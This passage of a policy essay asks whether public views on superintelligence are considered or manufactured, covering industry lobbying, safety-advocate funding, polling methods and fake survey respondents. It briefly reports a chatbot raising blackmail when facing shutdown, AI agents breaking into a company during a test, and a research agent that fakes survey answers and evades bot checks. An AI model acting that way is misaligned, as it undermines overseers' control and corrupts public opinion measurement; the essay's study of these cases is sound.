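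Government can also prop up an industry without giving it money. In the opinion piece *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue that Washington already does so through looser regulation and limits on companies' liability, though a legislator could favour easier permits for power lines without intending a bailout. The resolution would not stop this kind of help, since it covers only companies and financial institutions that are close to failing.

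### Growing too big to ban

A company can deliberately make itself hard to refuse. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Such a company may start in a legal grey area, grow "too big to ban" before regulators respond, and then call on its users for political support.

Uber did this in New York in 2015, five years before Proposition 22. When Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed new limits on the company, it added a "de Blasio" button to its app. Users who pressed it saw a predicted wait of 25 minutes and a link to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the city dropped the plan, at least for a while. Barry and Pollman's 2016 preprint of the article also describes how Uber sold rides at a loss to grow faster. A city that tried to ban Uber would face the people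 who had got used to cheap rides.

AI developers only partly fit the description. Building superintelligence isn't illegal in the United States, so they have no ban to overturn yet, but a developer that expects a ban has the same reason to grow quickly. Pollman and Barry apply their term to lines of business rather than whole companies, since Google could run a legal search engine while lobbying for laws that allow self-driving cars. An AI developer could likewise use a popular, legal chatbot to protect a superintelligence project that most of its customers have never thought about. It would only have to tell them that a ban threatened their chatbot, which might be true if the ban defined superintelligence too broadly.

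This may not work as well as it did for Uber. Barry and Pollman point out that the public has to like a company enough to defend it, and only 5% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll thought the organisations leading AI development represented their interests.

Waiting to see how a technology turns out makes it harder to change. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

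The dilemma makes it hard for a public to be well informed and free to refuse at the same time. Voters asked about superintelligence today would have to rely on forecasts. In ten years they might know far more, but their jobs and savings might depend on the answer. Collingridge's advice was to favour decisions that are easy to reverse. A temporary ban fits that advice better than superintelligence does, although a long ban would also do harm, for example by delaying medical treatments until they are too late for some patients.

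### Does familiarity win people over?

If using AI made people favour superintelligence, developers could wait for approval to grow. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, tested a similar idea in April 2023, when many people had hardly tried a chatbot. They randomly assigned 220 participants to have a short conversation with a chatbot or no conversation.

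People who talked with the chatbot feared it less, enjoyed it more and became more realistic about what it could do. They were somewhat less afraid of AI in familiar areas such as medicine, but their fear of more abstract or speculative uses didn't fall, and they didn't become more hopeful about what AI could do for society. Superintelligence is among the most speculative uses of AI, so the experiment gives developers little reason to expect that familiarity alone will lead people to approve of it. But the experiment was small, and one short conversation with a 2023 chatbot can't show how several years of daily use would change people's views.

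Polls since then show use and concern rising together. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who used AI for research rose from 37% to 51% in Quinnipiac's polls, while the share who thought AI did more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% to 55%. In the later poll, 27% of respondents had never used AI. Even if all of them thought it did more harm than good, at least 28% of respondents had used AI and held that view.

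Pew's surveys cover a longer period. In 2021, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one. By 2026 the ratio was over five to one (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Pew changed its description of AI slightly between the two surveys, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large shift.

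None of this shows that using AI makes people dislike it. Adults under 30 use AI more than older people do and are more likely to expect it to harm society, but that may be because they worry about finding a first job. News about AI has also changed a great deal since 2021.

A defender of the argument from adoption could reply that people's behaviour is better evidence than what they tell pollsters. Answering a survey question is free and takes ten seconds, while using a chatbot takes time and sometimes money. Regular users also know from experience what they are getting. In Pew's survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said they hurt it. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is harmful but uses it heavily may just be repeating what they have heard.

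This is a good reason not to ban chatbots based on a poll. But users are deciding whether a chatbot is worth having in a world where it already exists and other people use it. The TikTok users made the same kind of decision, and many of them still wanted the platform gone. Knowing that a chatbot writes good emails also gives its users very little evidence about whether anyone could control superintelligence.

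Counting use as consent would also give developers a less favourable result than they might expect, because non-use would then have to count as opposition. In Pew's survey, 51% of US adults did not use chatbots, though many of them have probably just never needed one.

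## Do safety advocates manufacture opposition in the same way?

Some of the AI industry's defenders say that opposition to AI, rather than support for it, is manufactured. The symmetry objection is that safety advocates create opposition by the same means the industry uses to create support. If this is true, a poll in which most people reject superintelligence is no better evidence of what the public wants than one in which most people accept it.

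### The case against the advocates

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting the government to write rules that suit a particular company, such as safety requirements that a rich developer can afford and a small rival can't. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

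Sacks was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. 404 Media's *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke* quotes Clark describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei also rejected the charge, and investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

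A few weeks later Sacks extended the accusation to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, explains that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors: Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She estimates that these donors have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity. All four have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made preventing human extinction one of its priorities.

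The objection is serious even without a secret plot. Suppose a few donors pay for research that finds AI dangerous, for fellows who advise politicians on that research, for reporters who cover it, and for polls that show the public is worried. Even if everyone they pay is honest, the public would hear one small group's concerns from many seemingly independent sources. Some of this has happened. Politico reported in 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Moskovitz's foundation Open Philanthropy "effectively created", had funded fellows who worked on AI in Democratic senators' offices. The Future of Life Institute published its own poll alongside the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

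However, the $1 billion includes technical research, some of which Open Philanthropy funded at OpenAI and Anthropic themselves, so it is not a publicity budget. Coefficient Giving, as the foundation is now called, told Roytburg that AI has enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that the foundation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on both. Critics of AI also have other funders. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a pooled fund for work on subjects such as democracy, workers' rights and journalism.

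Some of the criticism comes from groups that don't side with the industry. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that a focus on human extinction can seem neutral while drawing attention away from harms AI is already causing. Coca-Cola's research on exercise drew attention away from sugar in much the same way.

### Paying for reporters and videos

The clearest parallel with the industry's funding is in journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, Time and NBC News. The center says its fellowship offers early-career journalists a nine-month placement and a stipend of up to $70,000. Open Philanthropy recommended one grant of $575,000 for the fellowship. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another safety donor, each gave between $100,000 and $1 million, according to the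 Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

In late 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. One of the groups in the story was the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter, but not about the reporting itself, and that NBC then quietly added a disclosure.

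Tarbell says it never directs coverage and that fellows and their newsrooms have "total autonomy". The doubts about OpenAI's agreement with the talk show TBPN apply to this assurance too. Tarbell also chooses which subjects to fund. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) lists six topics for the 2026 grants, including "accountability reporting on frontier AI companies" and AI's effects on workers. None is about AI's benefits, although a reporter could cover those in an explainer.

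The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. But it didn't compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who also write a lot about both subjects. Some of the fellows' stories were favourable to AI, and Tani notes that others criticised Anthropic.

OpenAI gives news organisations more money than any of these grants provides. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports a new two-year deal with the American Journalism Project. But the first phase of that partnership mainly helped newsrooms use AI, whereas Tarbell pays people to report on it. In this respect, safety donors' money is arguably more directly tied to coverage of AI than OpenAI's is.

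Safety groups also pay for online videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. All the videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 got just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration with a YouTuber got 1.6 million. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced creators, requires 60% of the content they make during the programme to be about AI's impact on society.

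At a Frame event, the YouTuber Drew Spartz discussed his video about one of Anthropic's tests, in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of blackmail. The video flopped at first, but it reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail buried in Anthropic's paper. He said he now tells stories about AI taking over the world because they evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". That is close to what Sacks meant by fear-mongering, but whether it is fair to frighten people depends on whether the danger is real.

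### Accusations of secret backers

OpenAI raised its own version of the objection in court. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the company served two subpoenas, legal orders to hand over evidence, on the nonprofit Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy arrived as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Zvi, in *OpenAI #15*, quotes Calvin's complaint that the company asked for all his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies.

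OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company was preserving evidence for its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who owns a competitor. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he said Encode had sided with Musk early on and OpenAI wanted to find any conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. If a rival had secretly paid for the criticism, the public would have had good reason to want to know.

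But it is hard to see why that required all of Calvin's messages about a state bill. Zvi, who opposed OpenAI's lobbying, accepted that subpoenas are routine but thought the scope of these was unusual. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also publicly criticized the company's conduct.

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI also subpoenaed Tyler Johnston, founder and then sole employee of the Midas Project. OpenAI asked for all of the watchdog's funding sources. Johnston replied that the group had never spoken with Musk or taken his money, and would have said so if asked. According to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, he also said that insurers had refused to cover the group because of news about the subpoena. If Johnston is right, OpenAI's search for a hidden backer found none and harmed one of its critics.

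Opponents of data centres have also been accused of taking money from China. NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reported that this idea was spreading among wealthy investors, many of whom have money in AI. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". The investor Kevin O'Leary, who was planning a huge data centre in Utah, claimed that two organisations there were working on behalf of the Chinese government. Both denied it. Alliance for a Better Utah, one of the two, said O'Leary had claimed that millions of dollars were flowing from the Chinese Communist Party. NPR found from the group's tax documents that its revenue was about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade.

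A small Chinese operation used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres while posing as Americans. OpenAI banned the accounts, which were probably run by a private Chinese company for provincial governments. This was astroturfing on the opponents' side, though probably without their knowledge. But the posts got little attention, and Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, said, "The debate existed already." Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracks foreign influence campaigns, couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers but had found little evidence of a coordinated effort. A Gallup poll had found that 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities, so China would have had little need to invent opponents.

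### Did the worry come before the campaigns?

If advocates manufactured the opposition, it should have grown after they started campaigning to the public. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The table combines dates from Pew Research Center (2026) with the age breakdown from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

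| More concerned than excited | All adults | Under 30 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Almost all of the overall rise in concern happened between December 2022 and August 2023. ControlAI's collaborations and the Future of Life Institute's media programme date from 2025, so they can't have caused a rise in 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the videos as a change of strategy, after a decade in which safety donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars mainly on persuading elite institutions. That earlier spending doesn't seem to have moved the public much either, since concern was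 still at 38% at the end of 2022.

Support for a ban was also high in 2023, more than two years before the *Statement on Superintelligence*. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that 63% of US adults supported banning AI smarter than humans. But one in five respondents believed that some AI systems were already sentient, so the 63% may not reflect much knowledge of the subject.

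The timing doesn't completely rule out the advocates' influence. In March 2023, just before the survey's first wave that year, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI. The letter got a lot of attention and may have contributed to the rise. ChatGPT may have contributed too, since OpenAI had released it at the end of November 2022 and it gave millions of people their first experience of a capable chatbot. Pew's surveys are too far apart to separate the effects of the two.

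The figures for young adults are the best support for the symmetry objection. Concern among people under 30 rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026, as safety groups began paying for videos that young people are probably more likely to watch. Overall concern hardly changed because it fell by 9 points among people aged 50 to 64.

Fear for jobs is another plausible cause. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% over the same two years. That share also rose among people aged 50 to 64, from 69% to 72%, but their general concern fell, so fear for jobs can't be the whole explanation.

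Electricity bills probably explain opposition to data centres better than they explain these figures, since Pew asks about AI in daily life and overall concern stayed flat while companies were rapidly building data centres. The incidents of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, came after the latest survey. The incidents could have influenced the midterm voters who expected AI to do more harm than good, but so could the election campaigns.

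People's worries also don't fit well with the idea that safety donors created them. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks the risk to humanity's existence last among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, likewise told Roytburg that people mostly worry about things like cheating, bias and unemployment. But the donors also fund coverage of those subjects. Tarbell's fellows have written about cheating, bigotry in AI models and data centres' energy use.

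As evidence, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways besides safety donations. China's government controls the media, for example, so manufactured support might account for some of the 83%.

On this evidence, advocates probably didn't create most Americans' unease about AI. They may have added to it, especially among the young. Researchers could measure how much by showing the sponsored videos to a random half of a group.

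### Four possible differences between the two sides

A difference in money between the two sides matters mainly when it stops people from hearing the poorer one. A small budget doesn't make a misleading video more accurate. Advocates could still argue that, even if both sides shape opinion, the industry's influence is worse because it has more money. *AI Is So Inherently Popular That Companies Are Paying Influencers* (Plunkett, 2026) reports that AI companies have paid influencers up to $600,000 to promote their products, and a deal of that size would use up six months of the Future of Life Institute's planned video budget. But those deals advertise products rather than superintelligence, and Public First says it outspent Leading the Future in the midterms.

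Private gain is a better distinction, since most safety donors don't expect to make money from a ban. The best objection is that Anthropic funds the campaign for regulation while selling AI, and got early investment from Moskovitz and Tallinn. Stricter rules could hurt its rivals more than Anthropic, which makes Sacks's charge plausible for moderate regulation. But a ban on superintelligence would also apply to Anthropic and could reduce the value of its shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, worries about the opposite effect, that many people in AI safety are "too cozy" with the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them. Even people with nothing to gain can be wrong, or exaggerate for a good cause.

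Only developers control the assistants that a large part of the public consults, but advocates can pay to use those systems. Colin Allred, a Texas Democrat who had Public First's support, put a chatbot on his campaign website that ran on Claude and took the form of his six-month-old puppy. The Texas Tribune reports that his opponent accused it of spreading misinformation about his record. Allred's chatbot could talk only to people who visited his website, whereas a developer can change how its assistant answers everyone. This difference seems real, but it is between developers and everyone else rather than between the industry and safety advocates. Anthropic is on both sides of the debate over regulation and could slant Claude's answers in favour of the rules it wants.

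A final difference may be that blocking an irreversible act requires less consent than permitting it. If a patient refuses an operation because a friend exaggerated the risks, the surgeon still isn't allowed to operate. Likewise, a public that rejects superintelligence because of a lurid video hasn't authorised anyone to build it.

However, a patient's refusal binds only the patient, while a ban would also bind people who want superintelligence, perhaps because they have a disease it might cure. The state would enforce the ban against developers. No such ban exists yet in the United States, so advocates are asking the public for permission too. If they get a ban by deceiving voters, they wrong the people it restricts.

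It still matters that voters could repeal a mistaken ban but might not be able to undo superintelligence. This justifies stricter standards for permitting superintelligence than for a temporary ban. It is a weaker argument for a permanent ban, and it doesn't excuse deception in either case.

### Both sides under the five tests

| Test | Industry's side | Safety advocates' side |
|---|---|---|
| Claims were true | An influencer script made a doubtful claim about China getting children's data | A video put "murder" in its title because of a minor detail in a paper |
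| Source was disclosed | An influencer's post didn't name Build American AI | NBC's story didn't at first mention the Future of Life Institute's link to the reporter's funding |
| Other side was heard | OpenAI's subpoenas made criticism more costly | Tarbell's list of grant topics leaves out AI's benefits |
| View survives further information | Nobody has tested it for these campaigns | Nobody has tested it for these campaigns |
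| Refusal remained possible | Talk of inevitability discourages people from resisting | A permanent ban would leave supporters needing a new law |

These examples aren't equally serious. Leaving a topic off a grant list is much milder than demanding a critic's private messages, and a supporter who needs a new law can still campaign for one. The clearest failure on each side is a failure to disclose. The influencer campaign hid its sponsor from an audience that had come for lifestyle videos, and WIRED (2026) learned of it only because the marketing agency SM4 invited one of the magazine's reporters to take part.

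The NBC story resembles the hypothetical campaign that uses accurate evidence and conceals who paid for it. OpenAI apparently did not dispute the facts, but readers would have wanted to know that a group in the story helped pay the reporter. Most people who read the story before OpenAI complained probably never saw the disclosure.

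## How can considered opinion be told from manufactured support?

Both sides of the dispute over manufactured opinion use polls as evidence, but a poll counts every supportive answer equally. The answer may come from a person with a considered opinion, meaning a view that lasts after balanced information and a chance to weigh objections. It may also come from a person who made it up on the spot, or from a computer program.

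### Answers from people who have no view

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) studied Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides between interviews. If they had been changing their minds, their answers should have drifted further apart over four years than over two, but the answers matched about equally well over both periods. Converse concluded that some people held a steady view while others had none and answered more or less at random to be helpful. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes.

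His explanation gives a rough way to estimate how many people are guessing. Someone who picks yes or no at random will repeat their earlier answer half the time, so if 20% of respondents change sides between two interviews, about 40% have no view. Later researchers objected that people who do have views can also switch when a question is vague, because they understand it differently each time. This is a real problem for survey questions that use a word like "superintelligence".

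Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, had another explanation. They assumed that most people have conflicting ideas about most political issues and answer survey questions from whichever ideas come to mind first. Someone who has just watched a video about cancer research might support superintelligence, then oppose it two days later after reading about AI agents that broke into a company. Both answers would be sincere. A campaign could therefore raise support in a poll without changing anyone's beliefs, just by being the last thing people heard. Zaller (2012) accepted that his best-known book had neglected opinions that leaders find harder to shape, so the theory probably fits a new subject like superintelligence better than an old one like abortion.

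A question can also influence the answer by bringing ideas to mind. In a 1940 experiment, the pollster Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, and 62% said it should not. He asked others whether it should forbid them, and only 46% said yes. The question in a vote on superintelligence could also be worded with either "allow" or "forbid". The order of the answers can matter too, an effect that Krosnick and Alwin (1987) tried to explain. People who read a list tend to favour options near the top, while people who hear it tend to favour those near the end.

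Question wording has had modest effects on polls about AI so far. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that 51% of Americans would support a pause in AI research, compared with 58% to 61% in polls by YouGov. It thought its more neutral wording might explain the gap. The Center for the Governance of AI asked random groups whether people should carefully manage "AI", "robots" or both, and the choice of term made no difference.

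### What the Future of Life Institute's poll measured

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) contains the full results of the institute's poll. The firm surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, by text message and through an online panel of people who had signed up to take surveys. It weighted their answers to match the national population. The margin of error was 2.2 points, which accounts only for chance and not for any differences between people who answer surveys and people who ignore them.

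The poll used "superhuman AI" to mean systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table combines the firm's results with a breakdown from Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Transformer disclosed that its publisher receives money from the institute.

| When should anyone develop superhuman AI? | US adults |
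|---|---|
| Never | 30% |
| Only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 34% |
| Answers that the firm classed as ambiguous | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | About 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% |

The institute added the first two rows to get its headline figure of 64%. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the 5% in the last row as the only supporters of "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". That count seems too low, since companies already develop AI through what most people would call normal business processes. Bryson Gillette itself combined the last two rows, as the 16% who were "bought in" to development under current conditions.

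The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further in Hardin's press release, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure has to include everyone who was ambiguous, unsure or content with normal business processes.

An industry group could use the same table to announce that half of Americans would accept superhuman AI, because 34% would allow it once someone had confirmed it was safe and 16% would allow it now. That claim would be as accurate as the 64% figure, and about as incomplete. The 34% is also hard to interpret without knowing whose confirmation those respondents would trust. Hardin's press release mentions "scientific agreement", but a developer might claim that its own tests were enough.

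Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI, which said that proponents expected "enormous benefits", that critics warned of "extreme risks", and that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks. The survey also asked them to rate six benefits and six risks. Two-thirds thought solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and two-thirds thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to. The report presents these ratings before people's overall positions. If the survey asked for them in that order, respondents would have had both extinction and cures for disease fresh in their minds when they gave their overall positions. I think this makes the poll a better guide to considered opinion than a question asked without this background, though a few minutes of reading leaves little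 time for thought.

The firm also tested what people knew about AI. Among those with high scores, 72% did not support superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those with low scores. This gap does not clearly show that opposition grows with knowledge, because the test partly measured fear. The correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down, and people who already feared AI were more likely to get those right.

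Among people who work on AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 4% must have supported both, though the two are hard to reconcile. These respondents may have been agreeing with whatever they were shown, as Converse's random answerers might.

Other polls suggest how much the answer options matter. In the 2023 survey of attitudes to digital minds, 63% of Americans supported banning AI smarter than humans. Only 30% chose "never" in the institute's poll, which also offered a conditional answer. The polls were two years apart, so wording may not explain the whole difference. An earlier survey by Baobao Zhang (2019) found "mixed support" for developing high-level machine intelligence.

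Independent polls from 2026 mostly ask about topics other than superintelligence. Pew, for example, asks about AI in daily life, and someone could be excited about that and still want superintelligence banned. An industry sponsor could get a friendlier result by asking whether America should develop advanced AI under strong safety rules. Many of the institute's 34% could truthfully say yes, and the sponsor could count them as supporters.

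### Supporters who don't exist

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. Nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments it received were fake, according to *New York Attorney General* (Arbel, 2021), an article on the state's investigation.

The industry group Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated over 8.5 million of the fake comments, at about 50 cents each. Its contractors copied names and addresses they already had and claimed that these people had agreed to join. One contractor used information stolen in a data breach. According to internal documents, the campaign was meant to give the commission's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The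 attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", although she said the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role. Three of the contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million.

There were slightly more fake comments on the other side. A 19-year-old in California submitted 7.7 million in favour of net neutrality, and investigators couldn't trace another 1.6 million. Anyone who counted the comments would have learned almost nothing about public opinion.

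Polls are harder to flood because the pollster chooses whom to ask, but many pollsters choose from online panels that almost anyone can join. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built an AI agent that completed surveys for about five cents each, answering as an invented person with a particular age, income and home state. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, questions meant to catch bots and careless people. When Westwood told it to favour one party, it did so on almost every question while still reporting the invented person's original party.

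Westwood then looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential race, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. But the race was extremely close, and faking a large majority would take far more. If 40% of real people support superintelligence, a poll of 2,000 respondents would show 60% support only if 667 of them were fakes who all said yes. If the pollster drew respondents at random from a panel with 100,000 real members, that would require adding about 50,000 fake members to the panel.

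Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that completing one survey is much easier than surviving on a well-run panel, which checks devices and tracks each member's behaviour over time. The journal that had published Westwood's study rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, a company that runs such a panel, and another used to advise it. Prolific also funded a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by humans, but about 16% of 400 from a thirteenth, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

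Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) give the best estimate so far in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried their detection tests on 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed at least one of the five best tests. The failure rate on seven online platforms ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a version of Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text.

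Mechanical Turk respondents were more accepting of using AI to answer surveys than the people tested in person, but the difference lost statistical significance once the researchers removed the suspect responses.

One agent, whose designer knew all the tests in advance, evaded every test it faced. It cost $6.23 per survey, while respondents earned $1. Zhang and colleagues found that gap reassuring because nobody could make money that way, but a political campaign wouldn't need to. At that price, 667 fake responses would cost about $4,200, so the main obstacle would be getting enough accounts onto the panel.

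Real respondents can also use AI to write their answers. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. If people paste a question about superintelligence into an assistant and submit its reply, the poll will partly measure the assistant's output, and the company seeking permission may have built that assistant.

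### What each check can detect

Pollsters have several ways to look behind a headline number.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-verified sample | Invented respondents and people who answer twice | Real people who let a chatbot answer |
| Split wording | Support that depends on how the pollster asks | A campaign that raises support under every wording |
| Repeated interviews with the same people | Answers given at random | Steady views that rest on a false claim |
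| Knowledge questions | People who don't know what they are approving | Well-informed people who have heard only one side |
| Counter-argument test | Support that an objection can quickly reduce | Whether people change back a week later |
| Deliberative polling | What people think after hearing both sides | What everyone who didn't take part thinks |
| Comparing areas with and without a campaign | How much a local campaign changed opinion | National campaigns, and whether the methods were fair |

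Westwood recommends recruiting people from a list of postal addresses, because someone who wants to fake responses can't choose which homes receive an invitation. This costs more than an online panel, and many people throw the invitation away.

A pollster who uses counter-arguments to test how firmly people hold their views on superintelligence has to test both supporters and opponents. Some supporters will change their answer after hearing the best objection, but opponents might be just as likely to change theirs after hearing the best argument in favour. Testing only one group would make its opinion look weaker than the other's. The pollster also needs a control group that hears no argument, since some people will change their answer anyway.

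In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample, give them balanced briefing material, and bring them together for a day or more to discuss it in small groups and question experts. Then they ask the same questions again. This method comes closest to measuring considered opinion, and AI mediators may make it cheaper. But the organisers decide what counts as balanced, and the results show the views of people who have studied the subject, which the wider public hasn't.

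Comparing areas works best when researchers or campaigners choose at random which areas get the campaign first. In real campaigns, campaigners choose places where they expect to do well, so support there might have risen anyway. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing changes in support instead of final levels. If support rose from 35% to 60% in towns with a campaign and from 35% to 48% in similar towns without one, the campaign probably accounts for about 12 of the 25 points. Online advertising makes it harder to find towns without the campaign, because a video aimed at one place can spread to all the others.

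### Checking a poll that finds 60% support

Suppose an online poll of 2,000 Americans finds that 60% want companies to build superintelligence. All the numbers here are invented. The table shows what five checks might find if the support is considered, shallow or fake. Except in the first and last rows, the "fake" column describes the original online sample, which includes 667 fake respondents.

| Check, in order | Considered | Shallow | Fake |
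|---|---|---|---|
| Support in a new sample drawn from postal addresses | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Support when the question mentions medical cures, then when it mentions loss of control | 61%, 58% | 73%, 47% | 61%, 59% |
| Respondents who change sides within a month | 4% | 20% | 4% |
| Support after hearing the best objection | 56% | 41% | 59% |
| Support in a new sample after a weekend of deliberation | 58% | 38% | 40% |

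The identity check has to come first because fake respondents can pass some of the other checks better than real people do. An AI agent instructed to support superintelligence will keep giving the same answer and express no doubt, so fake support looks almost exactly like considered support in the second, third and fourth rows. Only checks that bring in new, verified people expose it. If 40% of the new sample supports superintelligence, there is no majority to investigate, and the pollster should throw out the original poll.

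If the new sample also shows 60%, the pollster can split it randomly in half and give each half a different wording. With 1,000 people in each half, a gap of up to about 4 points could be due to chance. For the considered supporters, the gap between wordings is 3 points, so the wording may have made no difference. For the shallow supporters, it is 26 points, and whether there is a majority depends on the wording.

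The repeated interviews show how much of the 60% support reflects a real view. In the shallow case, 20% changed sides, so on Converse's assumptions about 40% have no view. Half of those people would have said yes by chance, making up 20 of the 60 points. The remaining 40% really support superintelligence, and 20% really oppose it. Supporters still outnumber opponents by two to one, but they are not a majority. In the considered case, only 8% have no view, and 56% are steady supporters.

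The objection and the weekend of deliberation then test whether people still support superintelligence once they know more. Knowledge questions would help interpret the results. If most of the people who change their minds hadn't known that superintelligence means something more powerful than today's chatbots, they may have approved of something else. If they had known, the arguments probably persuaded them.

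Real polls would seldom give results this clear. Support might hold steady for a month and then collapse during deliberation, because people were firmly attached to an opinion they had never heard anyone challenge. In that case, I would give the deliberation more weight, provided that both sides had agreed on the briefing material. A poll can also contain both fake responses and shallow support, and the pollster would then have to remove the fakes and repeat the remaining checks.

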